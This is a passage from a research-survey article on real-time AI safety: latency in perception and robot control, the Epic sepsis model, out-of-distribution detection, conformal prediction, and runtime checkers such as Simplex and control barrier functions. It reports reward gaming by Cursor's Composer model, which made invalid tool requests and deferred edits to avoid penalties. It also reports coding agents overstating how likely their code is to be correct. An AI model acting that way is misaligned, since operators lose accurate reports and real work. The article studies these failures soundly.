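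Waiting for a fresh frame raised the score because the detector's output described a more recent scene and was scored no later. The medium-speed detector finishes its first frame at 57 milliseconds, when the newest frame is 23 milliseconds old. It finishes its second at 113 milliseconds if it starts on that frame at once, or at 123 if it waits until 67 milliseconds for the next one. In either case, the benchmark doesn't score the new output until 133 milliseconds.

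The forecasting method was a Kalman filter, a standard technique that estimates each object's speed from successive detections and moves its box forward to the present. The filter helped much more than the scheduling did, and it made a slower detector worthwhile by making up for part of the extra delay. In a simulation with unlimited GPUs, the best score was 20.3, still about half the score in the ordinary test. Extra GPUs let the system start on more frames, but each frame takes as long as before.

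Later researchers built the forecast into the detector. According to *DaDe* (2022), one such detector, StreamYOLO, was the best performer of its time but always predicted the next frame, so it could fail badly when processing took too long. *Towards Latency-Aware 3D Streaming Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2025) extended the test to systems that estimate positions in three dimensions.

An engineer can't predict from these scores how many crashes a detector would cause. The benchmark doesn't use the detections to drive a car, and it penalizes a misplaced box around a parked van as much as one around a child in the road.

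### Deadlines that change with the road

Gog and colleagues connected timing to crashes in simulation. In their design, D3 ("dynamic deadline-driven"), a deadline policy sets how long the car's software can take to respond. The version they tested estimates the stopping distance from the car's speed and reaction time, and shortens the deadline if another road user would be too close by the time the car stopped. It then divides the total time among perception, prediction and planning.

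Each component tries to use the most accurate method that normally finishes in its share of the time. If it overruns, a handler sends a quick substitute so that the next stage can start. For example, the planner can reuse its previous plan, shifted to the car's current position. After several missed deadlines, the policy can switch to a simple safe action such as braking or pulling over. On a 50-kilometre drive, the car missed 0.6% of its overall deadlines without these handlers and none with them.

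The researchers drove their own software through 50 kilometres of deliberately difficult simulated traffic under four scheduling methods.

| Scheduling method | Collisions |
|---|---|
| Components run at fixed intervals based on worst-case times | 78 |
| Each component runs when all its inputs have arrived | 36 |
| Fixed deadlines, best setting | 34 |
| Deadlines that change with the situation | 25 |

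The paper mainly claims a 68% reduction in collisions, from 78 to 25. Most of that reduction comes from abandoning the worst-case schedule, since the method with no deadlines had only 36 collisions. Changing the deadlines resulted in nine fewer collisions than the best fixed setting, but chance alone could produce a gap of that size if collisions are independent.

Two staged scenarios give a better reason for varying the deadline. In one, a person walks out from behind a truck while the car is going 12 metres per second. The car avoided a collision with a fixed deadline of 200 milliseconds. With longer deadlines it reacted too late, and with a 125-millisecond deadline it had to use a detector too weak to pick up the person until they were 12 metres away. In the other, the car approaches stopped traffic at 10 metres per second with a motorcycle partly hidden from view, and only fixed deadlines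 of 400 milliseconds or more avoided a collision. No fixed deadline prevented a collision in both scenarios, but the changing deadline did. At the highest speed in each scenario, though, the car still crashed with the changing deadline, and it hit harder than with the best fixed deadline.

### How robots act while they compute

Many recent robots use vision-language-action (VLA) models, which turn camera images and an instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", into movements. These models are too slow to choose each movement separately. In *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, Black, Galliker and Levine (2025) used robots that needed a command every 20 milliseconds, but their model, π0.5, took 76 milliseconds to run, plus 10 to 20 milliseconds of network delay.

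The model therefore predicts a chunk of actions at a time, in this case 50, which is one second of movement. In a simple setup, the robot carries out part of the chunk, then stands still while the model computes the next one. To avoid the pause, the robot can request the next chunk early and keep following the old one until the new one arrives. The motors then always have a command to follow, but the commands are still based on old images. By the 25th action of a chunk, for example, the image is about half a second old, plus the time the model took to compute the chunk.

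Switching chunks mid-movement can cause a jolt. The old chunk might take the arm over an obstacle and the new one under it, and a robot that averages the two could drive the arm into the obstacle. When Black and colleagues added 100 milliseconds of delay, the averaging methods made the arms shake enough to trigger a protective stop.

Their solution, real-time chunking, makes each new chunk continue the old one. π0.5 produces a chunk by starting with random numbers and refining them in five steps. At each step, real-time chunking also pulls the new actions towards the old ones planned for the same moments. The pull has full strength for the actions that the robot will already have carried out by the time the new chunk is ready. For later actions it fades:

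`W_i = c_i·(e^(c_i) − 1)/(e − 1)`, where `c_i = (H − s − i)/(H − s − d + 1)`

The weight `W_i` is the strength of the pull on action `i`, counting from zero. `H` is the length of a chunk, `s` is the number of actions the robot carries out between requests, and `d` is the delay, measured in actions. With a chunk of 50, a request every 25 actions and a delay of 6, the first six actions have a weight of 1. The next one has a weight of 0.88, an action halfway through the remaining overlap has 0.19, and the last 25 have zero because the old chunk ends before them. So the robot can change its plan in response to the new image, but not abruptly.

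Black and colleagues tested the method on six tasks with two-armed robots, including lighting a candle, plugging in a network cable and folding shirts. Adding 100 or 200 milliseconds of delay didn't reduce the amount of work done per minute, whereas it steadily reduced the output of robots that paused between chunks. The tests show that the robot can keep working smoothly despite the delay, but they provide much less evidence about whether it could catch something, because objects like shirts and cables don't move by themselves.

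Real-time chunking also increases computing time. The increase was 28% in the original tests, and *Same Path, Less Time* (2026) reports 79% for the same model on a different setup.

### How success falls as delay grows

Agouzoul (2026), in *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models*, compared real-time chunking with three other methods on a simulated robot arm. With no delay, real-time chunking had the highest success rate, about 75%, but with a delay of 20 actions its rate was about 20%. The success rate of a method that adds a small network to correct each action using the latest image fell only from about 70% to 58%.

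The comparison may understate how well real-time chunking works. The simulated arm carried out all 50 actions of each chunk, leaving no overlap with the next, while Black and colleagues require an overlap at least as long as the delay. However, Agouzoul also tested the method with a suitable overlap on a different set of simulated tasks, and it was still barely better than simply switching chunks when delays were long. *JEPA-Tuner* (2026) also reports that real-time chunking and its trained variants lose much of their success at high delay.

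Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of delay on VLA models in *VLALagBench*. They took simulated tasks that three public models could nearly always do with stationary objects, and made the target move along a closed path. They ran each combination of speed and delay 200 times. When the target was almost stationary, a 200-millisecond delay changed π0.5's success rate by only a few percentage points. When the target moved at 10 centimetres per second, a 100-millisecond delay cut its success rate at setting a bowl on a moving plate from 71.5% to 40.5%. Its success rate at picking up a moving bowl fell only from 86.5% to 74.0%.

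Wen and colleagues traced the losses to two causes. One is the age of the image. The bowl has to land within 3 centimetres of the plate's centre, and in an extra 200 milliseconds the plate moves 2 centimetres. The other is the pause between chunks, which makes the arm fall behind its target. For a robot that pauses, the average age of the image behind an action, counted in control steps, is:

`(s − 1)/2 + d`

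As before, `s` is the number of actions between requests and `d` is the delay. Requesting chunks early removes the pause but doesn't make the images more recent. In dropping an object into a moving basket, a task that allows much larger errors, this alone raised π0.5's success rate from 48.5% to 81.5% at a delay of 200 milliseconds.

A robot can act on more recent images by requesting a new chunk as soon as the last one arrives, which changes the average image age to `(3d − 1)/2`. With a delay of one step, its images are one step old on average, compared with two steps for a pausing robot that has no delay and takes five actions between requests. As a result, the delayed robot was often more successful on the moving plate than the one with no delay. However, this requires many more requests, and the advantage disappears when the delay is long.

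Tests on a real arm suggested the same pattern, but with only five attempts per setting. With stationary objects, every attempt succeeded at every delay. When a small bag moved at 2 centimetres per second, the robot picked it up and put it in a bowl in three of five attempts with a delay of 267 milliseconds, and in none with a delay of 467 milliseconds. The simulated models had also learned from demonstrations with stationary objects, and they moved the arm at nearly the same speed regardless of the target's speed. Models trained on moving objects might tolerate delay better.

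Splitting the model is another way to shorten the delay. *Decoupled Asynchronous System for Humanoids (DASH)* (2026) describes a robot whose large vision-language network runs in the background while a small network issues the actions. The action path takes 50 milliseconds whatever the size of the large network, compared with 103 to 243 milliseconds when the robot waits for both. Success rose by only 1.0 to 5.9 percentage points, though, and the small network had to be trained to work with out-of-date information from the large one. Without that training, the split system did slightly worse than the one that waited. *Acting While Understanding* (2026) reports a wider gap in a similar design, with about 319 milliseconds for the slow part and 5 for the fast part.

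### Onboard or in the cloud

A computer inside the robot or car avoids the network, but it has to be small and use little power. A data centre has faster chips, but the images and answers must travel over the network. Wen and colleagues estimated the total delay for four arrangements and measured π0.5's success in simulation with the plate moving at 7.5 centimetres per second.

| Where the model runs | Delay | Success |
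|---|---|---|
| Onboard computer | 73 ms | 84.5% |
| Nearby GPU over Wi-Fi | 38 ms | 95.0% |
| Shared server over 5G, five requests per second for each robot | 43 ms | 82.0% |
| Distant cloud server on a slow connection | 218 ms | 41.5% |

The nearby GPU did better than the onboard computer despite the network delay. The shared server was almost as quick, but it limited requests, so the robot acted on older images. The network delays are fixed estimates based on *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026), an analytical model of VLA performance. Real wireless delays vary, so a robot that depends on the network would also get occasional slow responses.

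*Managing Bandwidth* (2024) argues that cars will eventually need remote computing, because models keep growing while a car keeps the same chips for more than a decade. The main difficulty, it says, is deciding which tasks to send to the cloud as the available bandwidth changes.

A car's connection to the cloud can fail or slow down, and the car can't tell which has happened until an answer fails to arrive. *Leveraging Cloud Computing to Make Autonomous Vehicles Safer* (Schafhalter, Kalra et al., 2023) therefore treats the cloud as optional. The cloud runs the driving software speculatively to get more accurate results, and the car can always fall back on its own computer. In the simplest arrangement, both computers start on the same frame, and the car uses the cloud's answer only if it arrives before the deadline. Losing the connection then reduces accuracy but doesn't make the car miss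 its deadline. Schafhalter and colleagues tested the design in simulated driving scenarios, which provide weaker evidence than real connection failures would.

The fallback works only if the car is already driving in a way its own computer can handle. Suppose the cloud ran the accurate detector from the stopping-distance example and the car ran the fast one. At 20 metres per second, the car could just stop within the accurate detector's 72-metre range. If the connection failed, the car would need 60 metres to stop, but its onboard detector has a range of only 40 metres. It would have to brake for about a second to slow to a safe speed. A cautious planner would choose a speed that suits the onboard detector and treat the cloud's extra range as a margin.

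A robot with no adequate model on board can only carry out the actions left in its current chunk. A chunk of 50 actions, each 20 milliseconds long, lasts one second at most, or half a second if the robot has already used 25. The robot can't react to anything new during that time, so it may be safer to stop before the actions run out. A robot arm can often hold still, but a car on a motorway needs a plan for slowing down and getting out of the traffic.

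## Recognising unfamiliar inputs and changed conditions

Engineers can choose a car's speed to suit the measured range of its detector, but they cannot know in advance how well the detector will perform on objects or weather missing from its training data. They therefore also try to recognise such conditions as they arise, or retrain the model to fit them.

### Three kinds of change

A single input can be unfamiliar even when conditions haven't changed, like the sofa in the fast lane. Most classifiers have no "none of these" option, so a model trained only on cats and dogs has to split 100% of the probability between the two. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out that such a model may confidently mislabel an airplane that shares the features it uses to tell cats from dogs.

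Conditions can also drift over months or change within a week, and inputs that look ordinary may no longer mean what they did. Suppose a model has learned that doctors order a certain blood test only for very ill patients. If the hospital starts ordering the test for everyone, the model will overestimate the risk, and its confidence will still reflect the old practice. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes how even a small change can matter. A racing drone beat the Swiss champion by half a second, but lost easily to human champions after the organizers slightly altered the track.

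Sometimes the system's own decisions cause the change, an effect researchers call performative prediction. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) gives the example of a lender that charges higher interest to people its model predicts will default. The higher rate makes default more likely, so the records seem to confirm the prediction. The opposite can happen in a hospital when a warning leads doctors to treat a patient in time to prevent the illness, which makes the warning look like a false alarm. A model retrained on those records could learn that such patients are at low risk.

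### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American medical-records company, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic had built it using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters in three health systems from 2013 to 2015.

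*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019. The model's AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had stated 0.76 to 0.83, as Becker's Hospital Review noted in *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. The model raised alerts in 18% of hospitalizations and missed 67% of the sepsis cases. These figures imply that about 12% of the hospitalizations with an alert involved sepsis.

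Distribution shift explains only part of the gap. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which the researchers considered imprecise. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) add in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that the model used antibiotics as an input, and a doctor who prescribes antibiotics may already suspect an infection. Where the model was used clearly mattered too. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that its scores in outside tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

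### Detecting unfamiliar input

The simplest detector raises an alarm when the model's confidence is low. A classifier usually computes its confidence from the scores `f_1` to `f_K` that it gives the `K` possible classes:

`confidence in class k = e^(f_k)/(e^(f_1) + … + e^(f_K))`

Li and colleagues found that this method is still highly competitive on standard tests, but it measures doubt about which label fits. A blurred cat may get low confidence even if the training set contained many blurred cats, while the airplane gets high confidence.

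*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) shows that overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs follows from the mathematics of one very common type of network. These networks divide all possible inputs into a finite number of regions and compute each score by a linear formula within each region. As an input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers, it eventually stays in one region, and the gap between the top two scores keeps growing. With two classes, a gap of 5 gives 99.3% confidence and a gap of 10 gives 99.995%. Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common way to correct overconfidence, doesn't prevent this, because an input further away still reaches the same confidence. The proof doesn't strictly apply to photographs, because pixel values have a maximum.

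Hein and colleagues reduced overconfidence far from the training data by also training the network to be unsure about images of random noise. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) instead adds a class that dominates far from the training data. Li and colleagues argue that such additions don't establish whether an input comes from a different source than the training data, especially when it resembles that data.

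Another approach ignores the final scores and looks at the network's internal representation, the list of numbers `e(x)` that it computes just before them. One standard distance is:

`D(x) = min over c of (e(x) − μ_c) Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ`

Here `μ_c` is the average representation of class `c` in the training data, and `Σ` describes how much familiar inputs vary in each direction, so a difference counts for less in directions where they vary more. A large `D(x)` triggers the alarm.

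When Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs, this method had an AUROC of 0.537. The network had learned almost nothing that separates dogs from cats, because its training didn't require it. In larger networks, keeping only the most useful internal features raised the score by more than ten percentage points on average. But the best features for one type of unfamiliar image worsened detection of other types, and an engineer doesn't know in advance which type will appear.

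Engineers can also run several models, or sample several answers from one model, and treat disagreement as a warning. This takes extra computing time, and it fails when the models make the same mistakes, as models trained on the same data often do.

A detector that judges one input at a time is poorly suited to detecting drift, so operators compare statistics of recent inputs with those of the training data. If 10% of training patients were over 80 but 11% of the last 10,000 patients are, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, even though no single patient looks unusual. Operators can monitor a model's outputs in the same way. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) found that the share of patients triggering alerts from Epic's sepsis model rose from 9% three weeks before a health system's first COVID-19 case to 21% three weeks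 after it. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020 after nurses reported that there were too many.

The rise doesn't prove that the model had become less accurate. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker, and the researchers didn't check how many alerts were right. To check alerts, an operator needs the true outcomes, which may arrive hours later for sepsis and years later for a loan. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), a report from a US National Science Foundation workshop, identifies this lack of ground truth as the main limit on monitoring a running system.

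### Why most alarms are false

Suppose one input in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs while raising false alarms on 1% of ordinary ones. In a million inputs, the detector would catch 95 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and raise 9,999 false alarms, so only 0.94% of its alarms would be real. At 30 frames a second, a car with this detector would have a false alarm about every three seconds. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500 ordinary inputs.

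Requiring two alarms in a row helps less than it would if errors in successive frames were independent, because an odd shadow that triggers one false alarm will probably trigger another 33 milliseconds later. With independent errors, the detector would catch 90% of unfamiliar objects and about 47% of its alarms would be real, which would be a large improvement.

Epic's second sepsis model, released in 2022, had the same problem. In a 2026 study, Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems. It performed much better than the first, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 per encounter. They set the alert threshold in each system to catch 60% of patients with sepsis. But only 2% to 4% of the individual scores above the threshold came within four hours before the onset of sepsis, so staff would have to follow up 24 to 69 of them to find one true case. The threshold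 needed to catch 60% of patients also ranged from 14 to 37 on the model's 100-point scale, so a hospital that copied another's setting could have missed many cases or received far too many alerts.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a way to set such thresholds from data, with a guarantee. Suppose a model predicts how many days patients will stay in hospital. An engineer takes 999 past patients who weren't in the training data and calculates a calibration score for each, in this case the size of the model's error:

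`S(x, y) = |prediction for x − y|`

Here `x` is the model's input and `y` is the true length of stay. To be right 90% of the time, the engineer sorts the scores and takes the 900th smallest as the threshold. If that is three days, the system reports each new prediction as a range of plus or minus three days.

The guarantee holds if the new patient is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every order of the 1,000 patients is equally probable. The new error is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 1,000, so it has a 90% probability of being among the lowest 900. In general, with `n` calibration examples and a permitted error rate `α`, the probability that the range contains the truth is at least `n(1 − α)/(n + 1)`. This holds however bad the model is, although a bad model gives uselessly wide ranges. This probability is an average over all patients, so the ranges could be right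 95% of the time for routine cases and 50% for a rare disease.

Distribution shift breaks exchangeability. If a new illness makes hospital stays longer and harder to predict, the new prediction errors will tend to be larger than most of the earlier ones, and a three-day margin may cover far fewer than 90% of patients.

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed adjusting the permitted error rate after each outcome:

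`α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t))`

The target `α` stays fixed, `α(t)` is the working value at step `t`, and `err(t)` is 1 if the true value fell outside the range and 0 if it fell inside. With a target of 0.1 and the step size `γ` = 0.005 used in the experiments, a miss lowers the working value by 0.0045, which widens the next range. A hit raises it by 0.0005, so one miss and nine hits leave it unchanged.

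After `T` predictions, the share of misses differs from the target by no more than:

`(max(α(1), 1 − α(1)) + γ)/(Tγ)`

This bound needs no assumption about the data. Starting from 0.1, it comes to 181/`T`, so the miss rate is within 18 percentage points of the target after 1,000 predictions and within one point after about 18,000. But the bound applies only to the average. From the same start, the method could miss 23 times in a row, about a month of trading days for a daily forecast, before the range becomes infinitely wide. The range would then always contain the true value, but it would be useless as a forecast.

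Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the volatility of 12 stocks. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis, ranges with a fixed `α` failed badly, while the adaptive ones still contained the true value close to 90% of the time. These rates were measured over two-year windows, which could hide a bad month. A larger step size `γ` reacts faster but makes the ranges fluctuate more. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) describes a later version that runs several step sizes at once and gives more weight to those that have done well. All of these methods need the true outcome soon after each prediction, so they suit stock prices much better than loans.

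### Abstention and cascades

When a model is unsure, the system can abstain, withholding the answer and passing the case to a person. Xing and Lin (2025), in *Looking Forward*, recommend abstention thresholds between the parts of an agent system, so that a doubtful output goes to a person or triggers a fallback before other parts act on it.

In a cascade, inputs on which a small model has low confidence go to a slower, more capable model. Suppose the small model takes 20 milliseconds and passes 10% of its inputs to a large one that takes another 200. The average delay is 40 milliseconds, but the P99 latency is 220. If conditions change and the small model has low confidence on 40% of inputs, the large model has four times as much work, and queues may form. A cascade also doesn't catch the small model's confident mistakes, because the small model doesn't pass those inputs on.

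In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested three models as coding agents on 100 difficult programming tasks, then asked each model to estimate the chance that its finished code was correct. When the code was wrong, the models were usually confident that it was right.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
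| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

The models' estimates barely distinguished good code from bad, with AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.58. This is a bigger problem than overconfidence, which alone would be easy to correct by lowering every estimate. An operator who accepted all code rated 70% or higher would have accepted 72% of the failures. Asking the models to look for bugs before rating the code cut this to 45% and roughly doubled the cost of the review. For GPT-5.2-Codex, though, the bug search lowered the ratings of good and bad code equally.

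Agreement among the models was also a poor sign of accuracy. When Kaddour and colleagues asked three models for predictions before any work had started, all three agreed on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. With 100 tasks, the differences between methods are uncertain, but the overconfidence is far too large to be due to chance.

Training can improve an agent's estimates of whether it will succeed. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (October 2026) describes rewarding an agent when its confidence matched the outcome. The agent got better at recognizing early which tasks it would fail, but generally not at recognizing which attempts at the same task would fail. An operator could use these estimates to send hard tasks to a person early, but not to choose the best of five attempts. The main tests used a small model in two text-based games.

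### Failure detection in robots

*SAFE* (2025) compares several warning signals on robots that run vision-language-action models. Its own method is a probe, a very small network that reads the robot model's internal representation and estimates whether the current attempt will fail. The table gives the best average AUROC for each type of signal in simulation, on tasks the detectors hadn't seen.

| Signal | AUROC |
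|---|---|
| Confidence in each action (two of the four set-ups) | 0.62 |
| Disagreement among ten sampled actions | 0.71 |
| Distance from past successes and failures | 0.74 |
| Trained probe | 0.78 |

The ranking of the methods varied between set-ups, and in one of them disagreement between sampled actions did better than the probe. But sampling ten actions took 1.5 to 2.2 times as long as sampling one, while the probe added less than a millisecond. The extra delay matters more than a few hundredths of AUROC for a robot with a deadline every few milliseconds.

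Conformal prediction on successful attempts sets the probe's alarm threshold, which changes over the course of a task. With `α` at 0.1, at most 10% of new successful attempts should ever cross it, provided that new attempts resemble the calibration attempts. This limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee that the probe will detect any failures.

*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a robot failure detector works under changed conditions. The detector became less reliable when the researchers changed the lighting, added clutter and reworded the instructions. They then added deliberately altered attempts to its training and calibration data, which improved the separation of successes from failures in all four set-ups. On a real robot running the model π0, the F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are right, rose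 from 0.41 to 0.54. A rule that flags every attempt would have scored 0.73, since more than half of the attempts failed. Such a rule would be useless in practice, so F1 is a poor guide here, but 0.54 is still too low to rely on. The method also prepares a detector only for the kinds of change its designers thought of.

### Updating models from live use

An operator can keep retraining the model on data from production instead of waiting for alarms. Researchers call this continual learning. The pace of updates varies widely. More than 100 organizations were still using Epic's first sepsis model in August 2025, three years after the company released its second, according to the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues. The company Cursor, by contrast, releases a new version of its coding model, Composer, as often as every five hours.

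Well-documented cases of models that learn from live use are still scarce. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) found few in its field, because many papers that call their results "real-world" report only simulations or tests on old data. The systems it found limited learning to a narrow component. At the ride-hailing company DiDi, for example, a learned model estimates long-run values, but an existing matching method still assigns drivers to passengers. *Interactive Training* (2025) describes a research model that imitates a computer's screen. The model was updated continuously while its developers collected 746 user sessions over 14 days.

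*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trains its model on users' reactions. The company collects billions of tokens from users' sessions and derives rewards from signals such as whether users keep the model's edits. It adjusts the model's weights to increase the reward, tests for regressions, and releases the new version if the results are good. By the company's own figures, in a comparison run on live users, edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. These gains are small, but they come from real use.

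The model also learned to exploit the rewards. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model made an invalid request to a software tool, so the model learned to make invalid requests on tasks it would probably fail, to avoid a penalty. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was making fewer edits and changed the reward. A fixed set of coding tests might have missed this, because the model could still write good code when it did edit.

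Five hours leave little time for testing, and a fault that affects one request in 100,000 is unlikely to show up before release. Frequent updates also strengthen the feedback loop in performative prediction, because each version learns from reactions to the previous one. Users now supply the training data, and some may be attackers. *Science of Safe AI* notes that medicine lacks statistical tools for retraining models on new patient data while keeping evaluation rigorous.

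Updates can also make the safeguards around a model unreliable. A probe like the one in *SAFE* depends on the internal representation of one model version, and a conformal threshold reflects that version's errors. After an update, both may be wrong even if conditions haven't changed. An operator who releases a model every five hours would have to recalibrate them just as often, using new examples with known outcomes, and for some tasks it takes longer than five hours to learn the outcomes.

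## Falling back to a simpler safe action

Alarms and retraining can reduce a model's mistakes but not eliminate them. Engineers can limit the damage with runtime assurance, in which a simpler program checks each action before it happens and replaces the unsafe ones.

### Checking that a way out remains

The learned controller proposes an action, such as speeding up for the next half second. A checker predicts the worst situation that could result, given what other vehicles or people might do, and determines whether a backup controller could still bring the system to safety from there. If so, the proposed action goes ahead; otherwise, the backup takes over immediately.

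Before approving an action, the checker has to confirm that the backup could still keep the system safe afterward, because by the time a danger is obvious, it may be too late to avoid. A car going 30 metres per second, ten metres from a wall, hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. If the system starts in a situation the backup can handle, and every approved action leads to another such situation, the system stays safe however bad the learned controller is. Engineers then need to verify only the checker and the backup, which can be much smaller programs than the learned controller.

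The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). One of Sha's examples was the Boeing 777, which had a sophisticated new flight controller and a backup based on the 747's. The new controller was supposed to keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the backup could handle. When a Simplex system switches to the backup, it gives it full control, so a small doubt can cause an abrupt manoeuvre. Designers must also decide when to hand control back, or the system may switch rapidly between the two controllers.

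### Shielding

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, so it may try dangerous actions before it learns that they are dangerous. A shield is a checker that prevents this. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) describes how a program can compute a shield from a safety rule and a model of the agent's surroundings.

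The program models safety as a game between the controller and its surroundings. Suppose a warehouse robot must never touch a forklift. The program marks every position where they touch as lost. It then marks any position from which the forklift could force them into a lost one, whatever the robot does, and repeats this until nothing is left to mark. A dead-end aisle may be lost even when it is empty, because a forklift could follow the robot in. The shield permits every action that can't lead to a lost position.

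A pre-shield removes unsafe actions before the model chooses, while a post-shield overrides the model's choice if it is unsafe. Both need an accurate model of the surroundings, and the computation grows quickly with the number of moving objects. On a floor of 100 by 100 squares, one robot and one forklift have 100 million combinations of positions, and a second forklift raises that to a trillion.

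Könighofer and colleagues describe two ways around this. One is to look only a limited number of steps ahead, as researchers did to enforce 43 safety rules in 31 Atari games. The other is to analyse, while the system is running, only the situations that could arise before the next decision. The version of this second method they describe has no upper limit on computing time, so it suits a robot that can stand still and wait, but not a car in traffic.

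### Control barrier functions

Cars and robot arms move continuously, so listing every situation is impossible. Engineers can instead write a formula, `h(x)`, that measures how much safety margin remains in a situation `x`. The situation is safe as long as `h(x)` is not negative. To keep it that way, the controller must satisfy this condition at every decision:

`h(x_next) ≥ (1 − γ)·h(x)`

The setting `γ`, which is greater than 0 and at most 1, is the largest share of the margin that the system may use up in one step. If the margin starts at zero or above, it can never become negative. If some available action always satisfies the condition, the formula `h` is called a control barrier function.

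A filter then picks the permitted action nearest to the one the learned controller proposed:

`u = the permitted action that minimizes (u − u_learned)²`

If the proposal is permitted, the filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, the filter changes it as little as possible, whereas a Simplex system would switch to the backup.

### One car following another

Suppose a car is following another on a motorway. Both can brake at 6 m/s², and a learned controller chooses the rear car's acceleration every half second. To keep the arithmetic short, the brakes respond instantly. By the stopping-distance formula, the gap that would remain if both cars braked fully from now on is:

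`h = d − (v² − w²)/(2a)`

Here `d` is the current gap in metres, `v` is the speed of the rear car, `w` is the speed of the front car, and `a` is the braking deceleration. If both cars are going 30 metres per second with a gap of 20 metres, `h` is 20.

The learned controller now proposes speeding up at 2 m/s². The checker assumes that the front car brakes fully at once, while the rear car speeds up for half a second and only then brakes. The gap left at the end would be:

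`h_next = 5 − 2.625u − 0.021u²`

With `u` = 2, the result is about −0.3 metres, which means a collision. A Simplex system would reject the proposal and brake, perhaps at the full 6 m/s². A filter with `γ` = 1 would reduce the acceleration to just under 1.9 m/s². Full braking leaves `h` unchanged even in the worst case, so at least one action is always permitted.

A smaller `γ` makes the car more cautious.

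| `γ` | Margin that must remain after the next step | Highest permitted acceleration | Gap needed to hold 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 m | 1.9 m/s² | 15 m |
| 0.75 | 5 m | 0 m/s² | 20 m |
| 0.5 | 10 m | −1.9 m/s² | 30 m |

With `γ` at 0.5, the car has to brake before anything has happened. Some caution also comes from simplifying the mathematics. Könighofer and colleagues note that one method uses only linear formulas, which are easy to compute but rule out many safe actions.

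### How the guarantee fails

The proof is about the numbers in the formula, and the sensors or the model of the car may have supplied wrong ones. These errors would each use up part of the gap at 30 metres per second:

| Error | Gap used up |
|---|---|
| The sensor reads the gap as 1 m longer than it is | 1 m |
| The front car is going 29 m/s, not 30 | 4.9 m |
| The brakes take 0.3 s to respond | 9 m |
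| The rear car can brake at only 5 m/s² | 15 m |

A car that holds its speed with the minimum gap of 15 metres has no margin for any of these errors. An engineer can add the errors to the required gap, but allowing for all four would triple it to about 45 metres, and other drivers would pull into the space. If one of them cut in 20 metres ahead at 25 metres per second, `h` would immediately be −2.9. The rear car would then have no guaranteed way to avoid a collision, even though its controller had followed every rule.

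Sensors can also register objects that aren't there. In *Safe AI*, Rueß and Burton (2022) mention lens flare in cameras and manhole covers that cause false radar reflections. A checker that acts on such a reading may brake hard with a lorry behind the car, and the formula doesn't account for this because it doesn't include following vehicles.

### Evidence from aircraft

The US Air Force began fitting its F-16 fighters with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system in 2014. The unverified controller here is the pilot, who may pass out in a hard turn or lose track of the ground. The system keeps predicting the path the jet would take if it rolled upright and pulled up, and compares that path with a terrain map. If the path comes too close to the ground and the pilot hasn't reacted, the system flies the manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot.

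The Air Force has credited the system with saving more than ten pilots. In 2016, a student pilot passed out over Arizona and the jet pulled itself out of the dive. Such cases are persuasive even without a comparison group, because an unconscious pilot could not have recovered. Pulling up is nearly always safe because the ground doesn't move, the map is accurate, and the sky above is usually empty, but a car has no manoeuvre as dependable.

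### Robotaxi crash data

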